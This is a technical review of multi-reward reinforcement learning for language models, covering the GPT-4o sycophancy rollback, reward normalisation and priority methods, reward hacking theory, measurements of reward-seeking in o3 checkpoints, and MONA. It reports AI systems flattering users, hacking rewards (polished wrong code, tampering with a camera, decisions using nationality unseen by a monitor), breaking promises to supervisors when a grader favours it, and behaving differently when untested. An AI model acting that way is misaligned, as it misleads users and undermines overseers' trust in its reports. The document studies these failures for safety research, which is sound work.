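OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new reward may have tipped a model towards flattery. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

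Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and launched the model, which it later described as the wrong call. Its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned in training to win approval by flattery would therefore also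 do well on that part of the tests.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to testing for sycophancy before launches and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

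OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and names several changes that may have acted together. The explanation does not include the reward weights or results for a model trained without the new ratings, so it does not isolate a single cause.

### How normalisation changes the weights

GRPO and similar algorithms rescale rewards, so training may not use the weights a designer chose. The original GRPO adds up an answer's rewards and normalises the total within the group. In a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 give normalised advantages of -0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, so the answer that earns two rewards gets no more credit than the answer that earns one.

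*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed normalising each reward separately before adding them. If one answer earns neither of two rewards and a second answer earns one, the advantages are still -0.71 and 0.71, but if the second answer earns both, they become -1.41 and 1.41. Normalising again over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards.

GDPO did better than GRPO on most of their tests of tool use, mathematics and coding. These are some of the results, in per cent:

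| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| | Answers over the length limit | 14.2 | 14.3 |

Before training, the mathematics model scored 29.8 per cent on AIME and exceeded the length limit in 91.5 per cent of its answers. Compared with this baseline, GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while GRPO reduced accuracy. GRPO without division by the standard deviation also distinguishes total rewards of 1 and 2, but a tool-use model trained that way never learned the required format.

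Separate normalisation also changes the effect of a weight. In a group of one honest and one flattering answer, the primary reward gives them advantages of 0.71 and -0.71, and approval gives them -0.71 and 0.71. The flattering answer now scores higher overall only if approval has a weight above 1, whereas the threshold was 0.6 with the raw scores. The sizes of the differences no longer matter, so the threshold would still be 1 if the honest answer were better by only 0.01 on the primary reward.

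Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, give an extreme example that combines a reward for correctness with a length reward that wrong answers cannot earn. If all eight answers in a group are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer gets a combined score of -2.47. In a group with four correct answers of ideal length and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets -1.87. A correct answer can therefore be penalized more for a trivial difference in length than a wrong answer is for being wrong.

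Later comparisons found no consistent advantage for GDPO. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, GDPO's average over 15 benchmarks was slightly above GRPO's on one model and up to 1.4 points below it on two others. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, measured average accuracies on mathematics of 50.9 per cent for GDPO and 51.0 per cent for GRPO.

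### Protecting performance on the base task

Two related methods add a constraint so that an auxiliary reward cannot pull performance on the primary reward below a reference level. Both maximise

$$J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J$ is the expected primary return, $H$ is the expected auxiliary return and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The learner trains on the reward $(1+\alpha)r+h$, in which $r$ is the primary reward and $h$ the auxiliary one. The multiplier $\alpha$ rises when the learner does worse than the reference on the primary reward and falls when it does better.

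Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, designed EIPO for exploration bonuses. Ideally, the reference is a policy that is optimal for the primary reward, so any policy that satisfies the constraint is also optimal, and the bonus decides only between policies that earn the same primary reward. Because nobody knows the optimal return in advance, the practical algorithm trains a second policy on the primary reward alone and uses it as the reference. If that policy gets stuck at 40 per cent of the attainable reward, the constraint requires only 40 per cent. The algorithm also estimates the return of one policy from the other's attempts, which assumes that the two policies stay similar.

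On 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of beating an agent trained on the game score alone, compared with 49 per cent for an agent that added the bonus with a fixed weight. In a smaller set of games, EIPO also beat agents with a fixed weight tuned for each game. The best balance between score and bonus changed during training, and a fixed weight cannot adjust to that.

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) chose a different reference for their method, HEPO. They used a policy trained on the auxiliary reward alone, because hand-written rewards for robots often work better than a sparse reward for success. HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating this reference across 29 simulated robot tasks. Potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy, did no better than training on the primary reward alone.

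Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write auxiliary rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the performance of an agent trained on the expert-written reward, HEPO scored 0.94 with the students' rewards, and ordinary training on the same rewards scored 0.44. Two students had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet.

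Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy. Even a perfect solution to its constrained problem can score badly on the primary reward. In the business-plan example, a policy trained on approval alone always flatters and earns a primary reward of 0.7, so HEPO's constraint requires only 0.7. The flattering answer meets that constraint and has a higher total than the honest one (1.6 compared with 1.4), so HEPO's objective favours flattery. EIPO's ideal constraint requires 1.0, so its solution is the honest answer.

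### Using the extra signal only to explore

A designer who wants exactly the optimum of the primary reward can use the other signal to influence which actions the learner tries, but not to reward them. PIES does this, and RLTF-SD would do the same for language models if it kept its exact importance weights.

Such guidance matters most when the starting model almost never succeeds. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that GRPO makes no progress in this case. The disadvantage is that nothing encourages the final policy to keep behavior that the adviser wanted for its own sake.

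### Strict priority

A strict priority order is also called *lexicographic*, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that converge to policies that follow such an order. The value-based version learns a separate table $Q_i(s,a)$ for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose $Q_1$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then keeps the best of those by $Q_2$, and so on.

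This version provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and either discounting applies or every episode ends. The tolerance must also be positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which the designer usually can't know in advance. With a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. A small tolerance at each step can therefore add up. For example, $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ allow a loss of up to 1.

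With a priority order, unlike a constraint, the designer does not need to know what level of primary reward is achievable. But the guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may violate the order while it learns. Some other methods combine priorities with minimum thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods of this kind as heuristics that have no guarantees and could fail to reach the goal.

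A simple way to prioritize one reward over another when training a language model is *gating*, which gives the auxiliary reward only if the answer passes on the primary one. Liu and colleagues tested it because changing the reward weights had worked poorly. Short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, and halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers to AIME problems were too long. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

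With gating, the auxiliary reward can still reverse the order of two answers that both pass. CONCUR, the method of Leng and colleagues, prevents this by replacing the normalised auxiliary scores in each group with the closest set of scores in which an answer with a higher primary reward never has a lower auxiliary score. In the pair of honest and flattering answers, the approval scores of -0.71 and 0.71 both become 0, so the honest answer ranks higher whatever weight approval has. By default, CONCUR also gives equal auxiliary scores to all answers with the maximum primary reward, which removes the penalty for a difference of 0.01 in length.

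On three models, CONCUR averaged more than four points higher than GDPO across 15 benchmarks. Dropping the gated auxiliary rewards altogether raised mathematics scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four. CONCUR kept most of the gain in mathematics and also scored higher than GDPO in writing.

Leng and colleagues prove that CONCUR preserves the primary reward's order within a group if the primary reward gates all the others. They do not prove that an update raises the expected primary reward. They note that the rule is wrong for a designer who would accept a tiny loss on the primary reward for a large gain on another reward.

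Yuan and colleagues use a softer rule. Their method, PAPO, adds the auxiliary advantage in full when it has the same sign as the primary advantage. When the signs conflict, the combined advantage is approximately

$$A_{\text{pri}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is now the auxiliary weight. The bracket is always positive, so the auxiliary reward can weaken the primary advantage but can't reverse it. With a primary advantage of -0.5, an auxiliary advantage of 1 and $\alpha=1$, a plain sum would give 0.5 and reinforce the answer. PAPO gives about -0.02. A final normalisation can still change the sign, but Yuan and colleagues prove that an answer with a positive primary advantage always ranks above one with a negative primary advantage. PAPO does not protect the order of two answers that are both above average, so a large auxiliary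 advantage can lift the worse of them over the better.

In mathematics tests, PAPO averaged 59.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.0 for GRPO, and more of its answers met the length limit. The model had scored 53.4 before training, so training with GRPO on the plain sum of rewards had made it less accurate. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) applies priorities to teachers instead of rewards. For each answer, the student learns from the specialist model for the most important objective on which the answer falls short. The method also removes parts of the update that oppose higher-priority specialists.

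### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge scores one by one. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three criteria earns 2/3, where a pass-or-fail reward would give 0. Averaging the criterion scores also reduces noise. If the judge's errors on $K$ criteria are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$.

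The drawback is that partial credit rewards incomplete answers. Dash and colleagues compare a rubric with a single overall verdict, taking an update based on true pass-or-fail success as the ideal. For an answer that fails, the rubric's update is guaranteed to be at least as close to the ideal, in mean squared error, if

$$\big(1-q'+(p'+q'-1)\Delta\big)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le 1-q$$

Here $p'$ is the judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets, $q'$ is its accuracy on criteria the answer fails, $\Delta$ is the share of criteria the answer meets, and $q$ is how often the overall verdict correctly rejects a failed answer. With five criteria and a judge that is right about each one 95 per cent of the time, the condition holds for an answer that meets one criterion as long as the overall verdict rejects no more than 90 per cent of failed answers. For an answer that meets four, that limit drops to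 36 per cent. Partial credit is therefore most likely to mislead training when an answer is nearly complete.

In one set of experiments, rubric rewards raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. When the model acted as its own judge without safeguards, it learned to approve almost everything, and its score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits partial credit by giving some criteria priority. Its method, RLR3, trains models that answer questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of all the scores, but it drops to 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In a rubric for the median program, correct results on lists of even length could be essential and comments additional. A program that failed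 on those lists would then get a reward of 0, however good its comments were.

RLR3 also stretches the scores within each group, because an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten may both score above 0.9. This can make the priority rule harsher than it looks. Suppose every answer in a group scores at least 0.9 on two essential criteria. After stretching, only the best score on each criterion counts as fully meeting it, so an answer that scores 0.98 on both gets a reward of 0 if other answers score 0.99.

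Yu and colleagues compared RLR3 with training on final-answer checks alone, using three sets of training data. Across 15 benchmarks, RLR3 averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on the three sets, while final-answer checks alone averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The model averaged 73.5 before training. For both methods, they reported scores from the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores. The comparison changes the criteria, the stretching and the priority rule together, so it does not show how much the priority rule contributed.

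The gains also depend on accurate scoring, since training reinforces any answer that wrongly earns credit. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, one language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model is given neither the image nor the target, so it can't fill in an answer that the response lacks. In an audit, this set-up wrongly gave credit on 18.0 per cent of responses written to fool it, compared with 21.2 per cent without the program and 22.4 per cent when the model was given the target. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95 per cent in all three cases, so testing only ordinary responses would not have revealed the difference.

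## What can be guaranteed when the feedback is imperfect

A common argument for training on imperfect feedback runs as follows:

1. The feedback agrees with the target objective on the behaviour sampled so far.
2. Training raises the feedback score.
3. Therefore training raises performance on the target objective.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because training changes the policy's behaviour. The conclusion follows only if the feedback also agrees with the target on whatever the trained policy does, and samples from the old policy can't establish that.

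### How agreement disappears

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of program to compute a median, and a second model reviews them. The reviewer judges most programs correctly but greatly overrates a rare kind of incorrect program with polished comments.

| Program | Value by the target | Reviewer's score | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong | 0 | 0 | 59.9% |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 40.0% |
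| Wrong, with polished comments | 0 | 3 | 0.1% |

The reviewer is right about 99.9 per cent of programs, and its scores correlate with the true values at 0.98. If the designer checked 1,000 programs by hand, they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no overrated ones.

If training maximises the reviewer's score with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original model, the best policy is again the original one with each probability multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescaled. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

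| Training | Share of polished wrong programs | Average reviewer's score | Average value by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $\beta=1$ | 1.2% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 10.2% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 87.9% | 2.75 | 0.12 |

The first two rounds of training help, which might persuade the designer to trust the reviewer and train harder. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments, where the true and proxy rewards both rose at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. It also cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The GPT-4o update that flattered users may be an example from a deployed product.

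*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, the training with $\beta=0.25$ is reward hacking, because its true reward of 0.12 is less than the base policy's 0.40, and the training with $\beta=0.5$ is not. A policy can avoid reward hacking in this sense and still be far from the best. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for a reward repaired with feedback does at least as well as the reference policy. This doesn't imply that the repaired reward matches the target.

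### When improving one reward can never harm another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask for a stronger kind of safety. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the target, whatever route training takes.

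In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because it never ranks a worse plan strictly above a better one.

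This safety disappears once the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | Target (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy favours the first policy, while the owner prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards will always disagree like this about some pair of policies unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Only in those two cases are the rewards unhackable. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor or adding a potential-based bonus keeps the ranking the same, but leaving something out of the reward does not.

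The reason is that expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. In the example, the change is to clean the attic slightly more often and the kitchen much less often. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because each set still allows small changes in every direction. With a finite list of policies, however, some proxy always differs from the target in a meaningful way and is still unhackable.

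The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also applies to the sum of a base reward and a reviewer's score. Adding the score may remove many of the wrong rankings, but unless it removes all of them, it is still possible to increase the sum while harming the target.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition counts any reversal, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot whose reward would undervalue a solution to climate change. This hardly matters, because the robot won't find such a solution while learning to wash dishes. They advise restricting the policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

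### What a low test error guarantees

Designers often learn a reward function from feedback and then measure its error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a learned reward function with low test error can still produce a poor policy.

A short calculation shows what the test error does guarantee. Let $r$ be the true value of an answer, $\hat r$ the learned reward, and $\varepsilon$ the average size of the error $|\hat r-r|$ on the data. Suppose the trained policy makes no answer more than $C$ times as likely as it was in the data. Then each error counts at most $C$ times as much as before, so

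$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_r(\pi)|\le C\varepsilon$$

The reviewer in the median example has an average error of $0.001\times3=0.003$. With $\beta=1$, training makes the polished wrong programs about 12 times as likely, so the score and the target can differ by at most 0.035. With $\beta=0.25$, it makes them 879 times as likely, and the limit rises to 2.64. The actual gaps equal these limits, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

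Collecting more data of the same kind helps only up to a point. Even with an average error of 0.0003, a program that makes up 0.01 per cent of the data can have a score that is 3 too high. A low average test error rules out large errors on every answer only if it is small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. A language model can write so many texts that most have a negligible probability, so no realistic test can establish an error that low.

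Limiting the optimisation is more practical. One way is to leave the model unchanged, sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can't be chosen unless it is in the sample, so no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, and $C$ is at most $n$. With 16 median programs per question, the chosen program is correct 98 per cent of the time. With 1,000, the sample usually includes a polished wrong program, and the figure drops to 37 per cent, below the initial 40 per cent.

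A guarantee is available even if the feedback is worthless. If the target lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and KL is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. A divergence of 0.02 limits any loss to 0.1. It also limits any gain to 0.1. In the median example, training with $\beta=1$ has a divergence of 0.14, for which the bound allows a change of 0.26 in either direction. The target actually rose by 0.24. A designer who knew only the divergence could not have excluded a loss of about that size.

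### Does training favour the grader over the designer?

In the calculations so far, a policy is just a set of probabilities. A language model may also have learned that something grades its answers, and may act on what it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a test out of narrow habit without representing the grader. A reward-seeker can also behave well for as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so it is hard to distinguish from a model that does what its designers intend.

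In one example, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data nearby described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. Such examples are suggestive, but a model can act on its expectations about grading without writing them down. Models also often treat a statement about grading in the prompt as a test and respond to the perceived test instead.

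Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents reported that the grader rewards one coding style and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If $f$ is the first style, the measure is

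$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader rewards it}-\text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party prefers it}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The second party is essential because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everybody shared the newly learned preference. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

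Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the model trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points, and the method also identified the right party for the other two models. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that model.

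They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over every other party grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to the documents in general. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

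A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents report that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents report the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

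The late checkpoint could keep its promise, and did so 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. That was close to its rate before it had read any documents. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

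These experiments show that what a model has learned about its grader can change its behaviour, including its honesty. The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens this effect comes mainly from one training run, on mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the finding with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because it can reflect either a lack of reward-seeking or unsuitable documents.

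### Why varied training might strengthen reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical framework for such trends, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and test it on several training set-ups. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*, which explores it in a toy model. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

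As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can help in 1,000 attempts. If there are 1,000 kinds of task instead, it can help in only 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

Doing what the designer intends is a general strategy, as seeking reward is, and the two earn the same reward wherever the grader is right. The variety of tasks alone doesn't explain why a model would learn one rather than the other. But on tasks the grader gets wrong, only a reward-seeking model collects the full reward. Additional feedback can help by correcting the grader's mistakes. However, a reviewer whose judgement enters the reward becomes part of the grader, and a reward-seeking model may learn to satisfy the reviewer too. Trait Selection Decomposition should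 make these pressures easier to measure, but predicting which traits spread doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose changing which rewards can influence an action. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. MONA credits action $a_t$ only with

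$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards play no part, which amounts to setting $\gamma=0$, as TAMER did. MONA does so to stop the learner from profiting from plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

In one MONA experiment, a model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program that must pass them. Suppose the overseer gives 0.8 to any set of correct tests, and the program later earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.8 for easy ones, so it reinforces easy tests. Under MONA, both choices earn 0.8, so easy tests have no advantage, even if the overseer doesn't notice the problem.

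Farquhar and colleagues state the general result in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. When choosing an action, an agent under ordinary training has a control incentive over later states and rewards, but an agent under MONA does not. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

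They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Higher measured reward, but worse code on held-out tests | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Loan decisions that must ignore nationality | Decisions depended on nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
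| Pushing a block into a hole under a camera | Interfered with the camera to score twice | Pushed one block, as intended |

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. When they changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash with only two steps per task, and the third was a small grid, so it is unclear how well the method works on long tasks.

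The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen model that completed the loan task, the dependence on nationality came back. This requirement rules out several automatic sources of step rewards, including Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues that estimates the chance of success by completing the solution from each step. Such rewards assign credit well when the outcome is right, but when the outcome is flawed, they pass its mistakes back to earlier steps.

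A learner trained with MONA gives up any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later judged it brilliant, so a learner that depended on their forecasts would probably never have learned it. That loss would have been pointless in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but accepting it makes more sense when the base reward is a flawed proxy. The overseer's forecasts don't have to be perfect. In the grid, the learner still behaved well with noisy forecasts if it could look several steps ahead, but the interference returned when it looked too far ahead.

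MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as giving a flattering answer. If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, as in the standard version of GRPO, there are no later steps to ignore and MONA changes nothing. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. A model may also pursue plans it learned before this training, since MONA removes the incentive for such plans but doesn't check the policy for them. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

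### Which guarantees a designer can check

The designer can also measure the target directly on the finished policy. If trusted judges score its work on 1,000 independently chosen tasks, each between 0 and 1, the average score is within 0.043 of the policy's true average with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds whatever feedback was used in training, but only for tasks like those in the sample and only if the policy behaves the same way outside the test. A reward-seeking policy, which acts on what it expects a grader to reward, may fail the second condition by behaving differently when it expects no grading.

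| Claim | Assumption it needs | Can the designer check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged | The bonus uses the learner's discount factor and the potential is zero at the end | Yes, in the code. Whether the best policy is good by the target is a separate question |
| A learner can achieve low regret from written comments alone | The comments are unbiased, and the learner can interpret them and considers the true hypothesis | Only in part, on tasks with known answers |
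| Raising the feedback score never lowers the target | Both rank all policies identically | No, though a single reversal disproves it |
| The feedback score and the target differ by at most $C\varepsilon$ | The average error is $\varepsilon$, and no answer becomes more than $C$ times as likely | Trusted judges can estimate $\varepsilon$, but may miss rare errors. $C$ is at most $n$ when choosing the best of $n$ answers, and hard to bound after training |
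| The target changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ | The target lies between 0 and 1, and the tasks stay the same | Mostly, since the designer can estimate the divergence from the two models' probabilities |
| Training gives an action no incentive to influence later rewards (MONA) | Later rewards don't affect the update, and approval doesn't depend on the action's actual results | Largely, from the design of the training and the approval process |
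| The average on a test is close to the average in use | The judges are right, the tasks are representative, and the policy behaves the same when nobody is testing it | The first two in part. The third is the hardest, because any check is itself a test |
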